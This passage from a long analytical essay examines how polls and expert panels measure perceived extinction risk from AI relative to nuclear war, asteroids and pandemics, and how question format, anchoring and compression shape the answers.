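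The subject of the question probably mattered too. In Coleman and colleagues' American samples, the median for extinction from all causes over the next 100 years was 12% in March 2023 and 5% in March 2024. Both are lower than the 15% for AI alone, even though AI is only one of the possible causes and the AI question covered a shorter period. The samples were different, so no respondent necessarily gave inconsistent answers. But people who spend a whole survey thinking about AI may well find extinction by AI easier to imagine than people who get one general question about human extinction.

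Rethink Priorities' 15% for AI and the graduates' 2% for nuclear weapons therefore don't show that the public thinks AI is seven times as dangerous. If Rethink Priorities had asked the same Americans about nuclear weapons, they might have said 15% again.

### The 2026 expert panel

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in *Introducing LEAP*. The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%, far below the 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

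The public's figure was about half the superforecasters', though it should have been the highest if people exaggerated every danger from AI. One possible reason is compression, the tendency to state small probabilities too high and large ones too low. Another is that people may not realise how easily the threshold could be reached. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. The specialists mostly expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and someone who pictured an army of robots instead could reasonably have given a lower number.

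The superforecasters' answers changed even more with the severity of the event. In 2022 they gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, and in 2026 they gave a much smaller AI disaster a 70% chance by 2050. The people and the deadlines were different, but a ratio of more than 180 is too big for those differences to matter much. The public's 35% for an AI disaster is about 18 times the graduates' 2% for extinction, but only a little over twice Rethink Priorities' 15%. Together, the 35% and the 15% would mean that people expected nearly half of AI disasters to end humanity, which is probably another sign that the two figures don't reflect one consistent set of beliefs.

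The panel also answered questions about global catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in 2022. The institute asked about two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
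|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, which avoids the problem of dividing one group median by another. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. AI therefore stands out among the experts' worries if it improves quickly, but they attributed most of the risk to other sources if it improves slowly.

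Some experts thought the question made little sense because AI is becoming part of every other danger. If an engineered virus kills a billion people and its makers used AI to design it, it isn't obvious whether to count the deaths under AI or pandemics. Others thought the dangers without AI were substantial enough to count separately. A layperson who gives similar numbers to AI and nuclear weapons might be reasoning like the first group, for instance if they imagine an AI starting a nuclear war.

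The institute's summary reports the public's median only for the smaller AI event, so it can't replace the 2022 comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. But it does change the benchmark for AI, because the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. That ratio is about as large as the one between AI and nuclear weapons in 2022. Two members of the public could therefore give 2% and 10% for an AI catastrophe and both agree with the experts, if the first expected slow progress and the second expected rapid progress.

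## Where does AI rank among the causes of extinction people name?

In polls from 2023 and 2024 about the most likely causes of human extinction, the public ranked AI below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Asteroids have the lowest measured risk of the five, with about a one-in-a-million chance per century of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Pollsters can ask people to rate every cause, to choose from a list, or to name causes without prompting. Each method lets researchers compare several hazards within one sample, but none gives a probability.

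### Rating every cause

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how likely each of nine causes was to end the human race. It also asked how concerned they were about each cause they hadn't called impossible. The table shows the share who answered at least "somewhat". YouGov's article doesn't give the likelihood figures for pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so those are from a radio station's web page, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

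| Cause | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked above asteroids for concern but below them for likelihood. These rankings can be consistent because the likelihood question had no deadline. A person can believe that an asteroid will eventually cause human extinction without worrying about it today. "Concern" is also ambiguous, as Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out about an earlier YouGov poll. It might mean that extinction by AI is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the respondent feels anxious about it.

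Asking people to rate every cause is the best of the three methods for finding people like Ann, who gives every hazard the same number. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes and 17% about none, so nearly three-quarters were concerned about some but not others. This is evidence against the simplest form of general inflation, but the test isn't demanding, since someone concerned about everything except aliens would pass it.

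The method's weakness is that respondents can call any number of causes likely. The likelihood column adds up to 463%, so the average respondent considered between four and five of the nine causes at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Humanity can go extinct only once, so it is hard for that many causes all to be likely, although some of them overlap and "somewhat likely" may mean less than 50%.

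### Choosing from a list

Rethink Priorities avoided this problem in its poll of 2,444 American adults, also in April 2023, by asking for the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, asteroids, a pandemic with 8% and AI with 4%. Asteroids must therefore have got at least about 8%.

A forced choice shows which cause people think is likeliest, but not by how much. Someone who gives nuclear war a 20% chance and AI 19% will choose nuclear war, and so will someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd. In the same poll, 22% of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. At least four in five of them must have chosen another cause, so the 4% who chose AI understates how many people took the danger seriously.

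The share of people who choose AI also depends on how they feel about the other options. About 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, perhaps only because Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change.

YouGov's version of the question lets people choose up to three causes, so someone who chooses nuclear war can also choose AI. In Britain in 2023, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% a pandemic and 20% an asteroid. AI was chosen by 17%, the same share as the bees dying out.

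Even with these figures, we can't tell how many people consider asteroids more dangerous than AI. For example, 100 people might all put nuclear war first, climate change second and AI fourth. If 25 of them put asteroids third, and the other 75 put pandemics third and asteroids last, then asteroids would get 25% and AI would get nothing, even though three-quarters of these people think AI is more dangerous than asteroids.

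### Naming causes unprompted

A list can also suggest answers that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. To avoid this, Elsey and Moss (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

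| | Chosen from a list, Britain 2023 | Named unprompted, Britain 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids (all cosmic events in 2024) | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The fall in the nuclear figure is misleading, because many people in 2024 wrote only "war", which the researchers counted separately. Together, war and weapons of mass destruction came to 75%.

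The fall in the AI figure is harder to explain. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while respondents to YouGov's poll chose only about two. That difference should have raised every share by about half, taking AI from 17% to roughly 25%, but AI fell to 9%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. In either case, unprompted answers partly reflect whether a danger comes to mind and feels respectable to name, as well as how likely people think it is.

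### Dinosaurs, films and the news

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while YouGov found practically no change for other causes. People may rank disasters by how easily they can recall or imagine them, but the change could also be a sensible response to the news, because the danger of nuclear war had increased.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, because few disasters can have been easier to recall. In 2016, 27% of Britons chose a pandemic and 26% a meteor strike, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*. By January 2022, after nearly two years of COVID-19, the figure for a pandemic had risen only to 30%, according to YouGov's *Human extinction 2022*. Perhaps living through a pandemic made people think of the next one as likely but survivable.

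Films can't explain much on their own either. Many feature zombies and aliens, yet only 3% and 2% of Americans chose those when YouGov asked in August 2025. Killer robots are at least as familiar from films as killer asteroids. Hardly any blockbusters are about bees, which matched AI in the British poll of 2023. A film may help people picture a disaster they already think possible, but seeing a disaster on screen doesn't seem to persuade them that it could happen.

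Most people learn as children that an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs, whereas AI has never wiped out anything. This may lead people to name asteroids over AI, if they think first of what would kill everyone and only afterwards, if at all, of how rarely such large impacts happen. This is a guess, since the polls didn't ask people why they chose as they did.

The lack of a deadline in YouGov's question may help asteroids too, as they are a respectable answer over a hundred million years. But Elsey and Moss specified the next 100 years, and cosmic events still beat AI by 25% to 9%. (Their category included solar flares, so asteroids alone would have had somewhat less.)

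Familiarity with AI may matter more than films. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the AI users weren't just more anxious in general. But the AI users may have been younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI.

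Young Americans also rank the hazards differently from older ones. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction and 13% chose an asteroid. Among those aged 65 and over, 11% chose AI and 24% chose an asteroid. The youngest group had fewer than 300 people, so its eight-point gap could partly be chance. If the gap is real, the youngest adults don't share the wider public's ranking of asteroids above AI.

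### Has AI moved up?

Around the time ChatGPT came out, AI rose quickly among the causes of extinction that people in Britain named, but it ranked below asteroids in two American polls from 2025. All the polls in the table let people choose up to three causes from a list.

| YouGov poll | AI | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 5% | 26% |
| Britain, early 2022 | 7% | 25% |
| Britain, 2023 | 17% | 20% |
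| United States, August 2025 | 16% | 22% |
| United States, September 2025 | 12% | 25% |

AI was the only cause that a larger share of Britons named in the 2023 poll than in February 2022, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*. But people were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event. Coleman and colleagues' median estimates among Americans didn't rise after ChatGPT's release either. People seem to have added AI to the causes they name without becoming more pessimistic overall.

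The two American polls are six weeks apart, so the difference between them is unlikely to reflect a real change in opinion. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), it came seventh, because a volcano or tsunami and a religious apocalypse also ranked above it. Respondents to the second poll had just answered questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have made a religious apocalypse easier to think of. With about 1,100 people in each poll, a difference of four points could also be mostly chance.

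Nuclear war is still the cause of extinction that Britons name most often, and AI is far behind. Shawcroft reports in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for a campaign against nuclear weapons, that about two-thirds of Britons chose nuclear war in January 2025.

The best evidence that AI has moved up comes from unprompted answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans in four surveys to name three events that could cause extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a later, undated survey. If each survey had around 300 participants, as the group's description suggests, chance alone would rarely produce a jump from 15% to 24%.

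The group's researcher calls this a rough method, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. The group reports only the share for AI. Asteroids got 25% in YouGov's American poll of September 2025, so AI could get 24% and still rank below them. A reader objected that people may know about the danger from AI but think three other causes are more likely, and the researcher agreed.

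The researcher still thinks the method is better than asking for explicit probabilities. When the group also asked for those, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a threat to human existence at all. This is a problem for anyone who relies on percentages from the public, and the general-inflation hypothesis would predict it. But the group says the trends in the two kinds of answer were usually similar.

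AI has probably become a more common answer since 2022, but there is no good evidence that it has overtaken asteroids among the public as a whole, let alone nuclear war. The YouGov rankings from 2025 are more than a year old, and Americans have heard a lot more about the dangers of AI since then.

### Concern about AI alone

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another poll that month, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. These figures alone do not show that AI is now the public's greatest fear.

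But we can't tell where AI ranks from the 73% without a figure for at least one other hazard. If 85% of the same people had been concerned about nuclear weapons, for example, AI would rank below them. When 46% of people were concerned about AI in an April 2023 poll, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that could reduce such risks, wondered whether it could now worry less about sounding like science fiction. That was reasonable, but AI ranked only fifth of nine in the same poll.

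We also can't compare the 73% with the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023. YouGov asked whether a hazard "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction might well say yes to Quinnipiac and no to YouGov.

Other polls from 2026 suggest that the wording matters a lot. In March, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Since AI is a technology, that group should have included everyone who feared extinction by AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, though public opinion may have changed since March. Unless moderates were far more worried than either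 group, the overall figure must have been well below 73%.

Concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed from 45%. With Donald Trump in the White House, liberals were more worried than conservatives, just as the side out of power was more worried in the polls on nuclear war. If liberals have become more worried about every hazard, AI's rank among those hazards may not have changed.

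Concern about AI can also fall without changing AI's rank among the causes people name. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of Americans told YouGov in late 2024 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, ten points fewer than in April 2023. The share of people who named AI unprompted in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys showed no such drop between April 2023 and April 2024.

Naming a hazard seems to make people more concerned. In the April 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. The fallacy is about probability, though, and people can reasonably become more worried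 when someone mentions nuclear weapons. Because of this effect, Quinnipiac might have got a high figure for almost any serious hazard it named.

Asking about AI alongside other hazards doesn't necessarily lower the share of people who are concerned about it. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about AI without mentioning other causes of extinction, and 46% were concerned, the same share as in the later poll that listed nine causes. YouGov had changed several things between the two polls, so the effects of those changes might have cancelled out. The list was useful mainly because it allowed the 46% to be compared with the figures for other causes.

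People who fear AI may not think of it as a separate hazard. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Some of the experts on the 2026 panel noted that AI can be part of other dangers, so people in the 52% might well choose "a pandemic" from YouGov's list.

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only 2% both named it and thought it was likely to end humanity.

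## Does changing the question format change every estimate alike?

The graduates first gave humanity a 5% chance of extinction by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them again in a different way, their median estimate was 1 in 15 million. Their median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, describes the experiment in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

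The institute suspected that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, so it began the second survey with ten events whose probabilities are known. They ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

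| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| AI median divided by any-cause median | 40% | 50% | |

The public looked alarmist when it answered in percentages, because its estimate of 5% was five times the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction from any cause. It looked complacent when it answered as "1 in X", because 1 in 15 million is 150,000 times lower than that median. The lower figure isn't obviously more sensible, since it is less than a tenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids alone.

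The two medians fell by nearly the same factor, though, so the ratio between them barely changed. We would expect this if people had a stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers and only struggled to turn it into a number, but people with no view about AI could produce the same result. Both medians are slightly below the smallest example on the list, and someone who thinks any kind of extinction is less likely than a baby becoming president might write 20 million both times. Ann, who gives every hazard the same number, would make AI 100% of the total in either format. Neither median is for another single hazard, such as nuclear war, so they don't show whether AI would keep its rank.

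The shares of 40% and 50% are also ratios of medians, which can differ from the typical person's ratio. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 15 million and 1 in a billion, and the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million, 1 in 15 million and 1 in a billion, respectively. The medians are 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, as in the experiment, so AI appears to make up half of the total. Yet the second and third people attribute all of the risk to AI, and the first attributes almost none.

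A few different answers near the middle can move a median a long way, as in Greenberg's 2017 surveys, so the fall in the medians doesn't mean that everyone's estimate fell by a similar factor.

### Odds or examples?

In the second survey, people answered in odds instead of percentages, and they first saw examples of very rare events. Either change could have lowered the answers. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, are between 5% and 95%, whereas odds often describe much smaller chances, such as winning a lottery. On a scale from 0 to 100, 1% can look like the smallest answer short of "impossible". The examples may also have drawn answers towards one in several million, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

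The examples clearly affected some people's answers. When the institute repeated the survey without the lowest-probability examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggests that they may have had no idea how small the number should be, or that they may have been trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, 2% and 1 in 30 million could both mean "very unlikely", and neither would be much use in a calculation.

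Researchers would need two more groups to separate the effects of the two changes. In an online discussion of the results, one reader proposed showing one group examples of tiny risks as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and the other group everyday examples as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible. If only the second group did, that would point to the odds format.

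An example can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that deaths from stings were probably more common and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something about both ways of dying, including that some people are allergic to stings. Comparing the chance that AI ends humanity with the chance that a baby becomes president is much harder.

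Percentages can also mislead about how worried people are, even when those people are well informed. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was optimistic about the risk of extinction by AI but put the chance at about 15%. The median in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey was the same. At least some of those respondents may also have considered their estimates optimistic, so the median may be weaker evidence of public fear than it appears.

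### Would specialists change their answers too?

In the same online discussion, a critic asked whether high estimates of extinction by AI were just a result of anchoring. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably been smaller for experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

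The critic agreed the effect would be smaller for specialists but thought it could still be enormous. If a switch to odds lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. In 2024 Karger said the institute hadn't yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters.

The employee's reply is plausible, because people who have spent months writing out their reasons can rely on more than the look of a scale. But specialists saw numbers too, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median was 6% at the start of the tournament and 3% at the end. The material can't have determined everybody's answer, because the superforecasters had it too and finished at 0.38%.

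The superforecaster benchmark is subject to the same uncertainty. The claim that the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is 150,000 times too low compares the public's odds with superforecasters' percentages. Superforecasters might also have given lower answers if they had seen the ten examples. A fair comparison would use the same format for both groups.

### Twenty illnesses and injuries, four formats

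There is no reason to prefer either format as a measure of what people believe about extinction, and there is no measured rate to check the answers against. Researchers can, however, test formats on risks they have measured. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked about the chance of dying from various causes in four mathematically equivalent ways.

The study had 158 participants, about 40 for each format, and covered 20 conditions, from dental problems to cancer. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 who have a given condition. Another was told how many people had it and estimated how many of them died. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and a fourth was told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors. The table converts the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected. The estimates are geometric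 means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

| | Deaths per 100,000 | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Cancer compared with influenza | 28 times | 1,700 times | 6 times | 43 times | 6,000 times |

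People ranked the conditions in much the same order in every format, and the order was fairly close to the one in public health statistics. But the absolute estimates "varied enormously", as Fischhoff and MacGregor put it. Depending on the format, the same public would seem to greatly exaggerate or greatly underestimate the danger.

The gaps between conditions varied too, as the last row of the table shows. People thought cancer was deadlier than influenza in all four formats, but the ratio between the two estimates ranged from 6 to about 1,700. Changing the format also affected some estimates much more than others. The highest estimate for car accidents was about 220 times the lowest, whereas for measles it was only about ten times. So we can't count on estimates for other pairs of hazards to fall almost equally, as those for AI and for all causes did in the institute's experiment. A new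 format would probably keep the order of hazards that people consider very different, but it could easily change a tenfold gap into a twofold one.

The question about survivors per death is the closest of the four to "1 in X". If 99 people survive for every one who dies, the chance of dying is 1 in 100. The survivors question gave the least accurate answers overall. A typical individual estimate was wrong by a factor of about 33, compared with 10 to 13 in the other formats. Participants also agreed least about which conditions were deadliest. The group's estimate for cancer was more than 200 times too low.

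Yet it did better than the direct question about deaths per 100,000 for four of the five least deadly conditions, including influenza. A format that makes people think of large numbers may work well for rare events but badly for common ones. For asteroids, that would be a reason to prefer "1 in X". For AI, we couldn't choose a format on this basis without already knowing roughly how big the risk is.

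People who answer poorly in an unfamiliar format may still be able to use it. In a second experiment, participants made their estimates, learned the correct figures, and an hour later unexpectedly had to recall them. Recall was best in the group that had made the worst estimates.

### Sliders, ranges and logarithmic scales

Some surveys can't record very small probabilities. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people answered a question about extinction by AI in the next decade or two with a slider that moved in steps of 1%. Anyone who believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose either 0 or 1%, which is ten times what they believed. The slider also started at 0, which may have lowered some answers.

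Estimates chosen from ranges are also hard to compare with numbers people type themselves. Before a Harvard event, audience members choosing from ranges of probabilities gave a median answer of 40–60% for extinction or severe disempowerment by AI. AI researchers who typed their own numbers in 2023 gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the ranges among several possible reasons for the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably already more worried than most.

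A Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, gives some evidence about the effect of question format when people aren't shown a list of tiny probabilities as examples. People who estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower answers on average than people who estimated a percentage chance. Whether they counted slopes or days made no significant difference. But the median answers for the five danger levels ranged from 5 to 90, so the study doesn't show how people handle chances as small as one in a million.

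Unlike with percentages, a bigger X in "1 in X" odds means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake while filling in X would rank the hazards backwards. Asking "how many chances in a billion?" for every hazard would avoid the problem, though respondents might then think the answer should be tiny.

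Another option is a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies or divides the probability by the same amount. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a simple one for communicating risk, which gives an event of probability p a score of −log₁₀(p). A certain event scores 0, a 1 in 10 chance scores 1, and a 1 in 100 chance scores 2. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. When the question format changed, the graduates' answers moved from 1.3 to 7.2 for extinction from any cause and from 1.7 to 7.5 for extinction from AI. Both rose by almost six points, while the gap between them only went from 0.4 to 0.3.

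The logarithmic scale is useful for analysing answers, but it may be a bad way to collect them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites research in which even experts misunderstood such scales, with labels such as 10⁻⁴ causing particular trouble. It suggests labels that increase by a constant factor, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

Respondents could also approach a small number in stages. In a post by Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute asked for ideas for its next studies. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested first asking whether the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and only then asking for an exact figure. The institute planned to ask people whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. It also wanted to test forecasters in simulated worlds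 where researchers know the true probabilities. By the time of Karger's 2024 interview, a related experiment had a few hundred participants, and some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. But a format that improves forecasts of lightning strikes and bee stings might not improve forecasts of extinction, which has no record to learn from.

### Asking about causes separately

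Estimates depend on the number of questions as well as the form of the answer. If a survey asks separately about extinction from causes such as AI, nuclear war and disease, the answers can add up to more than the same people's estimate for extinction from any cause. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why. On this theory, people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and a more detailed description brings to mind possibilities that a vague one leaves out.

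In the theory, a judged probability is the support for one description divided by the total support for it and its alternative. Suppose "humanity dies out" brings to mind 5 units of support for a survey respondent, and "humanity survives" brings to mind 95. The judged probability is 5%. The respondent then judges five specific causes, and each brings to mind 2 units of support, against 98 for the alternative that this cause doesn't wipe out humanity. Each cause gets 2%, and together they get 10%, twice the estimate for extinction as a whole. The respondent has learned nothing new between the questions, but naming specific causes has brought more of the danger to mind.

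Limiting answers to whole percentages can have the same effect, even without a psychological bias. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction at 1%, but doesn't want to call any of eight causes impossible, has to give each cause at least 1% on a slider with steps of 1%, for a total of at least 8%. Some overlap between causes is also legitimate, since a nuclear war started by an AI counts as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one.

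The graduates' medians for AI and nuclear weapons add up to 4%, within their 5% for any cause, but that leaves only 1% for all other dangers combined. In Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, the median was higher when the question listed possible causes, which is more suggestive of a format effect, though the surveys were a year apart.

A survey could reduce the problem by showing people their own total and letting them revise it. Pinsent suggested a check of this kind. If someone put the chance of extinction at 1% for any disease and 0.8% for natural pandemics, the survey would show them that natural pandemics made up 80% of their estimated extinction risk from disease.

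Support theory is also a reason to describe all hazards in equal detail when comparing them. Suppose a survey has separate questions about terrorists using AI, AI escaping human control and AI starting a war by accident, but only one about nuclear weapons. The three AI answers could add up to more than the nuclear answer, even among people who fear both equally.

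## Do people overstate rare events and understate likely ones?

In a 2022 YouGov poll, Americans guessed on average that 21% of the country's adults are transgender. The true share is about 0.6%. People also underestimate large groups, and put the share of Christians far too low. In this pattern, called compression, low and high estimates both shift towards a middle value. If people also compress probabilities, they will overestimate the chance of extinction even if they aren't especially afraid of it. Researchers can't check the public's estimates of extinction against a record, but they have checked its estimates of many other things.

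### What kills Americans

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people knew the frequency of 41 causes of death. These ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases combined, which killed about 1.7 million people there each year.

In one experiment, 74 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated the number of deaths from each cause. To give them a starting point, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the geometric means of their estimates for some of the causes.

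| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by those told about vehicles | Estimate by those told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68, and the second group's by 244. Both groups tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. The change from overestimating to underestimating came at about 800 deaths a year in the first group and roughly 250 in the second, so it depended partly on the number people had just read.

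Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether compression occurs because people avoid writing very large or very small numbers. They asked other students how much more common one English word was than another. The true ratios went up to about 6,000 to 1, but the students' answers showed no compression, which suggests that avoiding extreme numbers isn't the cause. Their answers about occupations showed a little compression. We read thousands of words a day but hear of few deaths, so compression may be strongest where people have the least experience, which would make it very strong for human extinction.

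Well-informed people did only slightly better than students. In another experiment, 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in town, judged which of two causes killed more people. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 71% for students. But only 23% of them knew that strokes killed more people than accidents, and their estimates of how many times more common one cause was than another weren't significantly better than the students'.

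### Tornadoes and lightning

The students thought tornadoes killed five to seven times as many people as lightning, when the two killed about the same number. Compression can't explain this error, which Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed to a separate effect of vividness. They measured that effect by how far each estimate was above or below the flattened curve. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, cancer and accidents were above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes and heart disease, which they called "quiet killers", were below it.

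The local newspaper showed a similar preference. In 184 days of issues from 1975, it reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, one from lightning and none from diabetes. It covered homicides nearly ten times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. The more reports a cause of death received, the further people's estimates for it tended to lie above the curve, with a correlation of almost 0.6. The newspaper may have misled its readers, or reporters and readers may have found the same deaths memorable.

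Compression and vividness can also cancel out. Lightning deaths are rare, so compression should push estimates up, but they attract little attention, which should pull estimates down. The students' estimates for lightning were among the most accurate in the study, but probably not because they knew the risk well.

The researchers explained to 30 students that publicity and how easy an event is to imagine could distort their judgments, and asked them to avoid this. The students did no better than people who hadn't received the warning.

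### Immigrants, passports and washing machines

Researchers have studied people's estimates of population shares in far more countries than their estimates of causes of death. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their country was, for example, Muslim, Christian, unemployed or over 65. Of the 98 average estimates, 95 were wrong in the direction that compression predicts, which is too high for small shares and too low for large ones.

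Landy and colleagues think that most of the error comes from a sensible way of handling uncertainty, rather than from prejudice or media coverage, which journalists and political scientists had often blamed. If the first three trees you see of an unfamiliar species are enormous, you should guess that the species is tall, but not quite that tall, because those three may be unusually tall. Similarly, someone who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans can reason that most groups they know of are larger, and that they have probably overlooked a few people, so they raise their guess. It will then be too high even if what they have seen is perfectly representative.

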